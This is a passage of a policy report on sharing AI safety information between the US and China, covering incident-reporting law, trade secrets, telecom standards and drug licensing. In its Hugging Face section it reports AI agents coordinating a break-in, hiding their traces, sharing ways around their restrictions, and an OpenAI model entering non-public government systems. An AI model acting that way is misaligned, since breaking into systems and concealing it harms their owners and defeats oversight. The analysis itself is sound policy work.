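China's cyberspace regulator issued its National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They apply to organisations that run networks in China or provide services through them. Ordinary operators have four hours to report an incident that ranks as "relatively major" or worse, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An incident reaches that rank if, for example, it causes direct losses of more than RMB 5 million or exposes the personal data of more than a million people.

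The report must identify the affected systems and describe the damage, the response, the likely cause, the attacker's route and the flaws the attacker used. An operator that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and add the rest later. The operator must submit a full review within 30 days after dealing with the incident.

The measures do not exempt trade secrets. China's Cybersecurity Law requires officials to keep any trade secrets they learn confidential and forbids them to share those secrets unlawfully. Neither text specifies when officials may lawfully give a report to a foreign government, so the decision would probably be political.

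China regulates software flaws separately. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, the maker of a network product must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. A researcher generally may not publish the flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not give undisclosed information about it to any foreign organisation or person except the maker. These rules have no trade secret exemption either.

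The Log4j case shows how the two duties interact. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software library, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The rules allowed this because the foundation was the maker. But the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months for not promptly telling the ministry too. A Chinese engineer who found a similar flaw today could tell the American maker but not CAISI.

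| Rule | Who reports, and when | Trade secrets | Passing reports abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Must be reported if required; reports exempt from public records requests | Foreign governments are not listed as recipients |
| US critical infrastructure act | Operators covered by CISA's rule, within 72 hours | Must be reported if required; protection continues | Provides for use by federal bodies only |
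| China's 2025 incident measures | Network operators, within 1 or 4 hours in most serious cases | Must be reported if required; officials must keep them confidential | No express rule |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Makers of network products, within 2 days | No exemption | Researchers may tell only the product's foreign maker about an undisclosed flaw |

The Chinese ban applies to people and organisations that find or publish flaws, and would not obviously stop the ministry from sending the same information through the new channel. American officials could pass on a company's report if the company consented or if they first removed its trade secrets. If both governments wanted to, they could therefore use an official channel to share some information that a Chinese researcher is barred from sending directly.

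### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 nearly 700 OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face and then covered their tracks, according to *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026). That spring a group of OpenAI's agents had posted about 18,000 messages on a disused German wiki, where they shared ways to get around their restrictions. Neither case involved a Chinese model or laboratory, but Chinese developers distribute their models through Hugging Face and would have wanted to know at once whether the agents had altered any files.

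SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. There is no sign that it injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage. The best argument for a duty to report is that the agents deceived their developer by hiding their tracks. California would still have to show that the deception was meant to get around OpenAI's own controls, happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even if the duty applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report, and the state could then have chosen whether to tell the federal government.

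Suppose instead that agents from a Hangzhou laboratory had broken into a company in Beijing that hosts models. If the losses exceeded RMB 5 million, the host would have had to notify the regulator within four hours. If the agents had attacked a host in New York, that host would have had no duty to report, because it does not run a network in China. The measures would not clearly require the laboratory to report either, because its own network was unharmed. Chinese law is therefore weakest at requiring reports of the incidents that Americans would most need to hear about.

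Such cross-border incidents already happen. EconoTimes reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report this incident either.

### What an alert would contain

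The table divides an alert into eight fields, using the Hugging Face intrusion as an example. "Free" means that trade secret, privacy and vulnerability law would not normally prevent sharing. A government could still classify the information in any field.

| Field | Enough for a first warning | What the law may restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the intrusion began and when somebody noticed | Free |
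| Systems affected | A platform that hosts AI models | Free in outline; customer records meet privacy law |
| Behaviour | Hundreds of agents broke in together and hid their traces | Free in outline; full transcripts may contain trade secrets |
| Severity | A grade on an agreed scale | Free |
| Containment | Whether the agents have stopped | Free; the design of the defences may be a trade secret |
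| Logs | None, or a few suspicious network addresses | Privacy and trade secret law |
| Exploited flaw | The product, and whether a fix exists | Chinese vulnerability rules if the flaw is undisclosed |
| Training cause | "Not yet known" | Trade secret law |

People who favour starting with alerts argue that an early warning can be given with almost no protected information, while learning from an incident's cause takes much more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

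The claim about early warnings is mostly right. An alert about Hugging Face could have read: "Several hundred AI agents run by an American company have broken into a platform that hosts AI models and tried to hide their tracks. No government ordered this. The company is investigating." This alert reveals no know-how, personal data or software flaws, but Chinese officials could have used it to interpret similar activity on their own networks. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

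An undisclosed software flaw is the main exception. If agents are spreading through a flaw that nobody has fixed, a warning that omits the flaw gives defenders little to act on. But a Chinese company that told American officials about the flaw would probably break China's 2021 rules. American export controls are more permissive. They cover some technology for hacking tools, but exempt disclosing flaws to those who can fix them and exchanging information needed to respond to a cyber incident.

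Learning why the agents behaved as they did would require more information. OpenAI's engineers would want to know which training tasks had rewarded the agents for working around obstacles, and why the company's monitoring missed the agents' cooperation with each other. For outsiders to check the answer, OpenAI might have to show them transcripts, reward settings and parts of the training data, all of which are likely trade secrets. Attackers could also learn from the transcripts how the break-in worked.

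A useful lesson from an incident is often much shorter than the evidence for it. The Singapore Consensus found that known safeguards would have prevented many recent incidents. In such cases, the developer could help others by naming the safeguard, without revealing its training recipe. Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits would then be stronger reasons to keep quiet than trade secrecy.

The earlier sharing calculation can include those fears as an extra cost, C. A company then shares if d × H > p × (1 − r) × L + C. Suppose an alert is worth $5 million to a company because it reduces the probability of a $50 billion accident by 0.01 percentage points. The alert also has a 0.1% chance of leaking know-how worth $2 billion, which is an expected loss of $2 million if courts would restore none of it. The company then sends the alert only if it expects to lose less than $3 million from lawsuits and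 damage to its reputation. Perfect trade secret protection would raise that limit to $5 million, so a company that expects to lose $20 million in a lawsuit would withhold the alert even with perfect protection.

### How companies tell each other

Companies can share incident information without waiting for governments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs government research centres, has a scheme that lets participants exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. Companies also publish some cases. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of links to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate spying on about 30 organisations.

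Antitrust law makes some of this exchange risky, as Felstead argued about safety collaboration generally. Telling a rival that agents are attacking a certain server does not affect prices or competition between the two companies, but it might affect them if both companies agree not to release new models until they have fixed the problem. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less guidance on anything other than cyber threats.

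Congress had tried to remove the doubt with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share signs of a cyber threat as the Act prescribes. The protection lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress revived it with short extensions, so a company needs to check that it is in force before relying on it. The Act would be better suited to sharing technical traces of the Hugging Face break-in than to sharing a report that a model had lied to its developer without attacking anything. It also excludes foreign powers, so it could cover a warning to a private Chinese company but not one to a Chinese ministry.

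Liability is harder to avoid, because a frank analysis of an incident may show the victim's lawyers exactly what the developer should have done. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on its data breach. The bank had argued that the report was confidential legal work. Since then, lawyers have had good reason to advise companies to write less about the causes of incidents and to share what they write with fewer people, even when no trade secret is involved.

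The Entity List would probably not stop OpenAI from privately warning Zhipu that rogue agents had broken into a platform both companies used, because the fact that an attack happened is not technology. But unpublished instructions for rebuilding Zhipu's defences might require a licence.

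## The precedent of telecommunications standards

Rival telecommunications companies have shared technical knowledge between the United States and China for decades while suing each other over it. Engineers from Huawei, Ericsson, Samsung and Qualcomm write the specifications for mobile networks together, so a phone made in Shenzhen works on a network in Chicago. If patents and licences let these companies cooperate, a similar arrangement might work for AI safety.

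### How rivals write one standard

Most of the work on mobile standards takes place in 3GPP, a partnership of seven standards bodies from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Companies send engineers to its meetings with proposals, the engineers negotiate until almost everyone accepts a text, and 3GPP publishes the result for anyone to download. A company that wants to patent its idea applies before it submits the proposal, because the submission becomes public and could prevent the company from getting a patent in China.

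A standard-essential patent is one that anyone implementing a technical standard must use. Its owner could therefore shut a competitor out of the market or demand a very high price. The UK Supreme Court's *Unwired Planet International Ltd and another v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co Ltd* (2020) explains how ETSI, the European standards body in the partnership, guards against this. Members must declare any patents that the standard might use. ETSI then asks each owner for an irrevocable promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If an owner refuses, ETSI can suspend work on that part of the standard.

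ETSI does not check whether a declared patent really is essential, so companies that disagree have to go to court or arbitration.

The 4G standard specifies the messages that devices exchange, but leaves most of the devices' internal workings to their manufacturers. For example, when a phone is moving between masts, the network can instruct it to report a neighbouring mast whose signal is stronger than the current one by a set margin. If the current signal is −100 dBm (a measure of radio power), the margin is 3 dB and the network adds 1 dB to prevent constant switching, the phone reports the neighbour once its signal rises above −96 dBm. Every manufacturer can read this rule and must follow it, but how a chip measures a faint signal and how the network chooses between several masts can remain trade secrets.

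### A worked royalty

Unwired Planet, a company that makes its money by licensing patents, acquired most of its portfolio from Ericsson. In March 2014 it sued Huawei, Samsung and Google in London. The court tried four of its supposedly essential patents, found two invalid and upheld two, one of which concerned handing a phone over between different kinds of network. Google and Samsung settled, but Huawei went to trial over the price. Birss (2017), in *Unwired Planet International Ltd v Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd & Anor*, calculated the royalty on a 4G phone in four steps:

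1. Licences that Ericsson had already granted suggested that its 4G portfolio was worth 0.80% of a phone's price.
2. Unwired Planet's portfolio was 7.69% as strong as Ericsson's, so its starting rate was 0.80% × 7.69% = 0.062%.
3. That rate assumed six relevant patent families, as in the United Kingdom. (A family is the set of patents on one invention in different countries.) No other major market had more than five, so the rate for all major markets was 0.062% × 5/6 = 0.052%.
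4. Existing licences often charged less in China. The judge halved the starting rate there and again multiplied by 5/6, which gave 0.026%.

Huawei's phones sold for about $164 to $185 on average. On a $175 phone, Huawei would owe Unwired Planet about 9 cents in a major market and 4.5 cents in China. At the 0.2% rate Unwired Planet asked for in July 2014, it would have owed 35 cents. The judge found that all of Unwired Planet's offers were too high and all of Huawei's were too low.

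He checked the result by estimating that Unwired Planet owned 0.70% of the relevant 4G patents. If every owner charged in proportion to its share, royalties would total about 8.8% of the price, or roughly $15 on the same phone.

To do this, the judge had to examine licences that Ericsson and others had kept confidential. Both sides' lawyers could read them, but the two companies' own staff could not see some of the material, and the public judgment omits many of the figures. Courts can therefore set a price for shared technology without publishing all the confidential information involved.

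### WAPI, 2003 to 2006

A government can also write a standard that forces foreign companies to depend on domestic ones. In 2003 China adopted WAPI, a security protocol for wireless networks, and announced that wireless equipment sold in the country would have to use it. WAPI relied on an encryption algorithm, SMS4, that the government had not published, so foreign manufacturers could not inspect its security. InformationWeek reported that China restricted the necessary intellectual property to Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have had to form partnerships with them. These partners might also have been their competitors.

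Intel and other foreign companies objected, and American officials raised the matter with the Chinese vice-premier, Wu Yi. China shelved the requirement in April 2004. It then asked ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, to make WAPI an international standard. WAPI competed there with 802.11i, which came from the US-based engineering society IEEE.

Chinese delegates walked out of negotiations in Germany in February 2005, and WAPI's supporters refused to consider anything except full approval, according to an IEEE document described by Tech Monitor. In March 2006 ISO's members chose 802.11i. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reported that only eight of 25 had supported WAPI. WAPI's promoters accused its opponents of "dirty tricks", according to the Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006).

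The news report *ISO rejects China's WAPI wireless security protocol* explains that the secret algorithm contributed to the opposition. *ISO rejects WAPI (for now)* (Johnston, 2006) points out that China had already published the algorithm, SMS4, by the week of the result, so secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. The publication was late and only in Chinese, and some members may have seen no need for a second standard. In 2021 ISO added the same algorithm, by then called SM4, to its encryption standard, so its Chinese origin was not a permanent obstacle.

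China also complained about other countries' intellectual property. From 2005 to 2007 it argued at the World Trade Organization that countries could struggle to adopt international standards if patent owners had not disclosed their patents or agreed licensing terms. The discussion reached no conclusion, according to a presentation by Roger Kampf of the organization's secretariat.

WAPI is a warning against AI safety rules that make foreign companies pass a test only domestic companies can see. China had little security reason to hide SMS4, because a good encryption algorithm remains secure when everyone knows how it works. But a body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities has better reasons to keep its questions secret, so it would need another way to reassure foreign developers, such as letting an evaluator they trust inspect the questions.

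### Which court sets the world price?

Huawei wanted the English court to price only Unwired Planet's British patents. Birss held that reasonable companies would agree on a worldwide licence, because they would regard negotiating country by country as "madness". Huawei could accept the worldwide licence or face an injunction in the United Kingdom.

The UK Supreme Court upheld this approach on 26 August 2020. It reasoned that English judges were enforcing the owner's promise to ETSI, which covered a worldwide portfolio, rather than deciding whether foreign patents were valid. Huawei and ZTE wanted Chinese courts to hear a related case brought by another patent owner, Conversant. The Supreme Court refused because Chinese courts could not yet set worldwide terms unless both sides agreed. Conflict of Laws points out that Huawei made 64% of its sales in China and only 1% in the United Kingdom.

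Two days after the British ruling, China's Supreme People's Court ordered Conversant not to enforce a German judgment against Huawei. Conversant could be fined RMB 1 million a day if it disobeyed, according to China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU's Loss Regarding China's Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025). This was an anti-suit injunction, an order that forbids a party to start, continue or enforce a case in another country's courts. Lower Chinese courts soon issued four more, for ZTE, OPPO, Xiaomi and Samsung. All five helped device makers against patent owners, and one of those device makers, Samsung, is South Korean rather than Chinese. Some of the patent owners then persuaded courts in India, Germany and the United States to forbid the device makers from enforcing the Chinese orders.

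The European Union challenged the Chinese injunctions at the World Trade Organization (DS611). China denied having a distinct anti-suit policy, but a WTO panel found an unwritten one, because the Supreme People's Court had promoted the injunctions and the legislature's standing committee had endorsed them. According to the WTO's *China — Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (2025), Chinese policy documents had called for an anti-suit system "with Chinese characteristics". But the panel found no breach of TRIPS's patent rules, because it read them as requiring each country to protect patents only within its own legal system.

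On 21 July 2025 three arbitrators reversed that part of the decision. They heard the appeal because the United States had blocked appointments to the WTO's usual appeals body. They held that a country must also "not frustrate" a patent owner's use of rights granted by another member, as quoted in China IPR's *The WTO's Arbitral Decision on Chinese SEP Practices in DS 611* (2025). The award therefore gives some protection abroad to rights that are otherwise territorial. The South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) criticises the award for departing from established interpretations of TRIPS and reducing countries' freedom to set their own policies.

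China told the WTO that its Supreme People's Court had withdrawn the policy in a notice dated 23 September 2025, according to the European Commission statement in EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal* (2026). China's compliance is hard to judge. China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) reported no known new injunctions since the award. It also reported that the notice had not been found on the court's website in April 2026 and that official materials still praised the old orders. It added that European courts were using similar tools against each other. In a 2025 dispute between InterDigital and Amazon, courts in Mannheim and London issued competing orders to protect their own proceedings.

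The European Union's other complaint, DS632, concerns Chinese courts that set worldwide royalties without both sides' consent, as a court in Chongqing did in 2023 for Nokia's patents in a case brought by OPPO. China blocked the first request for a panel, The Express Tribune's *WTO to examine EU complaint over China high-tech patents* reported, but the WTO established one on 19 March 2026. The United States has reserved the right to take part as a third party. The case was still pending in late October, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *Hernández on Judicial Extraterritoriality* (2026).

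One objection to the European complaint is that European courts do much the same thing. Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* (2026) points out that German courts will ban a company's products unless the company takes a worldwide licence, even though they do not formally set the worldwide price. It also asks why Nokia's FRAND promise should not count as consent. The European Union could reply that promising a fair price is different from agreeing to let a Chinese court set it.

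Companies kept developing the standard during these disputes. 3GPP completed a major 5G release in July 2020, just before the fight over anti-suit injunctions began, and two more by mid-2024. The companies were fighting over the price of technology they had already published. An order from a Chinese court could delay a royalty payment, but the specification would remain public. A dispute over a laboratory's unpublished training recipe would be more damaging, because the laboratory could lose its secret.

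### Huawei on the Entity List

Export controls affected standards meetings more directly. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American engineers were unsure what they could tell Huawei engineers at those meetings. The department quickly issued a temporary licence that covered some work on 5G standards, as WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* recounts. But the uncertainty continued, and engineers from some American companies participated less in discussions, which gave Huawei more influence.

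In June 2020 the department let American companies disclose less sensitive technology to Huawei for standards work without a licence. In September 2022 it extended this permission to software and to other organisations on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) states that the aim was to ensure that export controls did not "impede the leadership and participation of U.S. companies". The exemption also helped Chinese companies to participate.

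In July 2024 the Commerce Department went further and stopped applying its export regulations to certain technology and software released for standards work, according to *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024). The exemption applies only if the participants intend to publish the resulting standard. It mainly covers items in the least restricted categories, along with some encryption technology.

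This exemption could be useful for AI safety. If an American laboratory needed a licence to send Zhipu an unpublished testing method privately, it could probably still present the method to Zhipu in a group drafting a public standard. Gesmer Updegrove, a law firm that advises standards bodies, noted that the 2022 rule also allowed listed companies to take part in conformance assessment, which checks whether a product meets a standard. The exemption would be less useful for a secret collection of questions about pathogens, because the questions might be too sensitive to qualify and would not appear in the published standard.

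The Huawei case suggests that an export control can disrupt cooperation that has survived years of patent litigation. It also shows that a government can remove much of that obstacle without changing intellectual property law, once its own companies start losing influence.

### Does the analogy hold for AI safety?

The case for using telecommunications standards as a model for AI safety rests on three claims about telecommunications companies: they share technology because their products must work together, they lose little by sharing it because their patents already publish the inventions, and royalties reward them for disclosure. If the same were true of AI safety, laboratories could share their work through standards too. The table shows whether each claim holds for three kinds of material.

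| Material | Must products work together? | Is the important knowledge already public? | Would royalties reward sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Usually not | Often only in outline | Possibly, but owners would struggle to detect use |
| Test protocols | No, but scores must be comparable | The procedure may be; the questions often are not | Rarely |
| Incident formats | Yes, the recipient must understand the alert | Yes, a blank form has no secrets | No need |

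Phone manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to adopt a common standard, because a phone that cannot connect to other companies' networks is almost worthless. An American company that owns a classifier for blocking dangerous requests has no comparable reason to share it with Chinese laboratories, since the classifier works equally well if they don't have one.

Some safety methods need a common format. Chinese rules have required labels in the metadata of AI-generated files since September 2025, and a platform can read another company's label only if it knows the format. AI agents from different companies may also need a common way to identify themselves and recognise an instruction to stop.

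Testers, by contrast, need a common procedure so that their scores can be compared. CAISI's two published scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench differed by three percentage points, so a small difference between scores from American and Chinese testers would mean little unless both sides had agreed how to run the test.

A telecommunications company that has already applied for a patent gives up little by publishing a proposal. Most safety know-how is unpatented, so a laboratory that put its training recipe in a standard might lose its trade secret and get no enforceable right in return.

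The telecommunications practice of publishing an interface while keeping the implementation secret may be easier to copy. A standard could set how many dangerous requests a classifier must stop and how many harmless ones it may wrongly stop. Each company could keep its classifier's training data and threshold secret. But a laboratory that did not know how to build such a classifier would learn from the standard only what results to achieve.

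Royalties would probably be too small to change a laboratory's decision about sharing a single method. In the earlier sharing calculation, a laboratory with no legal remedy would need $100 million in royalties to break even. At Unwired Planet's rate of 0.052%, licensees would have to sell $192 billion worth of products to generate that amount. At the 0.80% rate for Ericsson's 4G portfolio, they would need only $12.5 billion in sales, but one safety method is unlikely to be worth as much as that entire portfolio.

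The laboratory would also have to find out who was using its method. This is harder with a closed AI model than with a phone, because an engineer can observe a phone's messages and compare them with the standard. Charging for a safety method gives other developers a reason not to adopt it. A free licence would avoid that problem, but someone else would have to pay for the research.

A shared format for reporting AI incidents does not need royalties, because companies benefit from understanding each other's warnings. Huawei and ZTE already assign identification numbers under CVE, an American-run public catalogue of software flaws, so customers can tell when two warnings concern the same flaw. An AI incident format could work similarly, though a company that fears a lawsuit might still not report its incidents.

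The telecommunications model therefore works best for incident formats and test procedures. Companies own little of value in either, so intellectual property was never the main obstacle to sharing them. The model is much less useful for unpublished safety methods, where trade secrecy is a more serious obstacle.

### AI safety standards today

American and Chinese experts already meet to write AI standards. Their main forum is SC 42, a committee that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and Wael Diab will chair it until the end of 2027, according to ISO. Diab worked for Huawei when the committee began.

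Both countries were among more than 35 represented at SC 42's meeting in Singapore in April 2026, InDiplomacy (2026) reports. The agenda included a Singaporean proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). American delegates had also gone to Chengdu in November 2025 for a meeting of SC 42's parent committee, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*.

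SC 42's work has influenced Chinese standards. According to SESEC's *SAC SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates* (2026), a Chinese standard on managing AI risks draws on both SC 42's risk management guidance (ISO/IEC 23894) and China's own AI safety framework. Europe has also adopted ISO/IEC 23894. SESEC (2025) reported that China's national AI standards committee plans to submit more proposals to SC 42 and seek leading roles in work on governance, trustworthiness and data.

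Patents have probably been a minor issue in this work, because many of the standards deal with terminology, management and risk procedures. ISO and the IEC ask patent owners whether they will license essential patents for free or on reasonable terms, and leave out a patented technique if the owner refuses both. Copyright is a more ordinary inconvenience, because ISO sells most of its standards, whereas anyone can download 3GPP's specifications for free.

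The two countries work together at SC 42 but do not necessarily share their most sensitive safety knowledge. China does much of its detailed work in a domestic committee, TC260. Its AI safety group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting with more than 350 representatives in Shanghai in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). CEN-CENELEC (2026) reported that European standards officials also discussed testing methods and measures of quality with Chinese counterparts at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that summer.

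There is no public sign that the United States or China has asked SC 42 to help with their new incident channel. The committee could develop a common reporting format, but international standards often take years to finish. For the first alerts, officials would do better to agree on a short reporting form themselves and let the committee refine it later.

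## The precedent of pharmaceutical licensing

Telecommunications companies publish their inventions partly because their products have to work together. Drug companies have no such reason to help their rivals, so governments and charities have tried other ways to spread medical knowledge its owners would rather keep to themselves. They have overridden patents, negotiated licences, published trial results and exchanged confidential files between regulators.

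Three kinds of protected knowledge are involved in making and selling a medicine, and each has a different counterpart in AI safety.

| Protected knowledge | What it covers | How others can get the use of it | Closest counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | The drug or a process for making it, already published | A licence | A patented safeguard |
| Know-how | How to make the drug reliably and in quantity | Help from people who have done it | A training recipe |
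| Test data | Trial results submitted to a regulator | Publication, or confidential exchange between regulators | Results of safety evaluations |

### Compulsory licences

A compulsory licence is a government's permission to use a patent without the owner's consent. Article 31 of the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS, 2017) sets the conditions. The applicant must first have tried to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms, though a government can waive this in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The licence can't be exclusive, production under it must mainly supply the domestic market, and the owner must receive "adequate remuneration".

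Many poorer countries feared that richer ones would retaliate if they used article 31 to license AIDS drugs. In November 2001 the World Trade Organization's members responded with the Doha Declaration, which confirmed that each country may choose its own grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counts as an emergency.

India granted its first compulsory licence on 9 March 2012, for Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar. Bayer charged Rs 280,248 (about $5,500) for a month's treatment, and the Indian company Natco offered to charge Rs 8,800 (about $175), according to JD Supra's *The Anatomy of a Compulsory License*. India's patent controller found that Bayer had not met the public's reasonable needs, that most people could not afford the drug, and that Bayer did not make it in India. Khurana & Khurana's *First Compulsory License Grant in India to Natco* reports that the controller set a royalty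 of 6% and required Natco to treat at least 600 needy patients a year for free.

An appeals board upheld the licence but raised the royalty to 7%, according to PharmaBiz (2013). The Bombay High Court (2014) then rejected Bayer's challenge. At 7%, Bayer earned Rs 616 for each month of treatment that Natco sold, about 1/455 of what Bayer itself charged a patient per month.

The Nexavar licence worked because Natco already knew how to make the drug. Nexavar is a small molecule, which a competent chemist can copy and check against the original.

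### One export in two decades

A compulsory licence is of little use to a country without drug factories. Article 31 of TRIPS also made it hard for other countries to supply such a country under their own compulsory licences, which had to serve mainly their domestic markets. In 2003 the World Trade Organization's members waived this rule for medicines exported to countries that could not make them. The waiver became a permanent part of TRIPS, as article 31bis, in January 2017.

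An importing country must first notify the WTO of the drug and the quantity it needs. Unless it is one of the least developed countries, it must also show that it cannot make enough itself, according to the WTO's *Annex to the TRIPS Agreement*. If the drug is patented there, the country must grant its own compulsory licence.

Only one export appears to have resulted. In 2007 Canada let the generic manufacturer Apotex make 15.6 million tablets of a three-drug HIV pill for Rwanda (Intellectual Property Watch, 2007), enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year at two tablets a day. Apotex shipped them in September 2008 and September 2009, according to a Canadian statement published by Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines.

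According to campaigners quoted by Intellectual Property Watch (2009), Apotex then said it would not use the system again, because it had taken so long to get one licence for one drug and one country. *A one-time-only combination* (2013) adds that a poor country may face pressure from drug companies because it has to announce its plans in advance. Rwanda also had little need of a Canadian supplier, since it was already buying generic versions of the same pill from India.

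### The Medicines Patent Pool

Voluntary licences have reached far more people. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the global health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, negotiates a licence with a patent owner and offers sublicences on the same terms to any qualified manufacturer. A manufacturer that wants to combine three companies' drugs in one pill can get the rights from the Pool instead of negotiating with each company.

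In 2014 ViiV Healthcare licensed its HIV drug dolutegravir to the Pool. Generic manufacturers competed to make it, and in August 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poorer countries, announced a price of less than $45 a year for a three-drug pill containing it.

The Pool has also passed American technology to Chinese companies. In November 2021 Pfizer licensed its COVID-19 drug Paxlovid for sale in 95 countries, home to just over half the world's population. By the following March the Pool had signed up 35 manufacturers, five of them Chinese. China was not one of the 95 countries, so the Chinese manufacturers could make the generic drug for export but not sell it at home.

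Pfizer could set that limit because the licence was voluntary. Patent owners often leave out middle-income countries, where they hope to charge more. ViiV's licence for dolutegravir did not cover Colombia, which issued a compulsory licence for the drug in 2024.

### What patent licences could do for AI safety

Article 31 applies to most technologies, so it would also cover a patented AI safeguard. Suppose an American company held a Chinese patent on a durable safeguard for open-weight models and refused to license it. Chinese law would let the patent office grant a compulsory licence in the public interest, though the office is not known to have ever granted one for any technology. The US government can similarly use a patented invention or authorise a contractor to do so, and the owner can claim only compensation.

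The export problem would be smaller for software than for pills, since a Chinese laboratory could write and run the safeguard in China under a Chinese licence. Hardware could be harder, because article 31 restricts compulsory licences on semiconductor technology to public non-commercial use and cases of anti-competitive conduct, and article 31bis applies only to medicines. These limits could matter if the two countries agreed to verify each other's claims with devices built into chips.

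A patent pool for safety methods could easily be modelled on those in medicine, and an owner could again choose which countries and uses its licence covered. Demand would be weaker, however, because a generic manufacturer takes a licence to supply a drug that patients need, whereas a laboratory can often leave out a safeguard without losing customers. Neither kind of licence could help with an unpatented method that its owner kept secret.

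### Why permission was not enough for vaccines

Vaccine makers depend more on know-how than pill makers do. To make an mRNA vaccine, a company uses enzymes to copy genetic instructions from a DNA template, purifies the copies, and mixes them rapidly with fats to form particles about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide. Small changes in the mixing can change the particles and make the vaccine less effective. TRIPS requires a patent to explain the invention, but not how to make a hundred million doses reliably.

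Moderna's experience suggests that permission to use patents is of limited use without the patent holder's help. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. No other company brought a copy of its vaccine to market, though patents held by others may have deterred some, and any copy would have needed its own trials. By contrast, Lonza, a Swiss manufacturer, signed a contract in May 2020 and, with Moderna's help, was making the vaccine's active ingredient in two countries by early 2021.

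India and South Africa had meanwhile asked the World Trade Organization to suspend several kinds of intellectual property in COVID-19 products, including trade secrets. The decision that members adopted in June 2022 was much narrower and left trade secrets protected. It let developing countries authorise the use of vaccine patents for five years. They did not have to negotiate with the patent owner first or keep most of the doses for their own markets. China said it would not use the decision, and no other country is known to have used it. When the decision was adopted, many vaccine factories already had more capacity than orders.

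The World Health Organization (WHO) tried to rebuild the know-how. In June 2021 it announced a training centre in South Africa, where the Cape Town company Afrigen would learn to make mRNA vaccines and then teach manufacturers elsewhere. Moderna and Pfizer declined to help. Afrigen worked from published information, including a genetic sequence that Stanford researchers had read from leftover drops of Moderna's vaccine. In early 2022 Afrigen announced that it had made a laboratory batch of the vaccine.

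A laboratory batch needs much more work before it becomes an approved product. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines collapsed before Afrigen could sell one, and the programme turned to other diseases, such as tuberculosis. Help from Moderna might have saved Afrigen a year or more, but Lonza also had more money and experience than Afrigen, so comparing the two overstates how much Moderna's instruction helped.

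### Moderna, BioNTech and China

In October 2022 the Financial Times reported that Moderna had refused to hand over the core technology of its vaccine as a condition of selling it in China. The talks had collapsed after the company raised commercial and safety concerns. This looks like a clear case in which cooperation failed over know-how, because the company feared creating its own competitor.

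BioNTech, the German company that developed Pfizer's vaccine, was more willing. It licensed the vaccine to Fosun, a Shanghai company, in March 2020, and a year later the two companies planned a factory in China, with BioNTech contributing its know-how. Residents of Hong Kong and Macau could get the vaccine, but regulators in mainland China never approved it for general use. In March 2023 they approved a Chinese company's mRNA vaccine instead.

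Willingness to transfer know-how was therefore not enough to get a foreign mRNA vaccine to most Chinese people. Even if Moderna had agreed to China's terms, Chinese regulators might have refused to approve its vaccine. Similarly, if an American AI laboratory agreed to share a safeguard despite fearing leaks, Chinese officials might still prefer a domestic one.

### Can a government compel instruction?

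The vaccine dispute led many people to conclude that no licence can compel the transfer of tacit knowledge, meaning what skilled people know how to do but have not written down. This is correct for a compulsory patent licence, which stops the owner from suing but does not oblige the owner's engineers to help the licensee.

Governments have other powers, however. When American antitrust officials require merging drug companies to sell a product to a competitor, they often also require the seller to hand over manufacturing documents, provide technical help and let the buyer recruit its staff. Sellers comply because they want the merger approved, and officials can appoint a monitor to check that they do. A government could attach similar conditions to a subsidy or a purchase contract.

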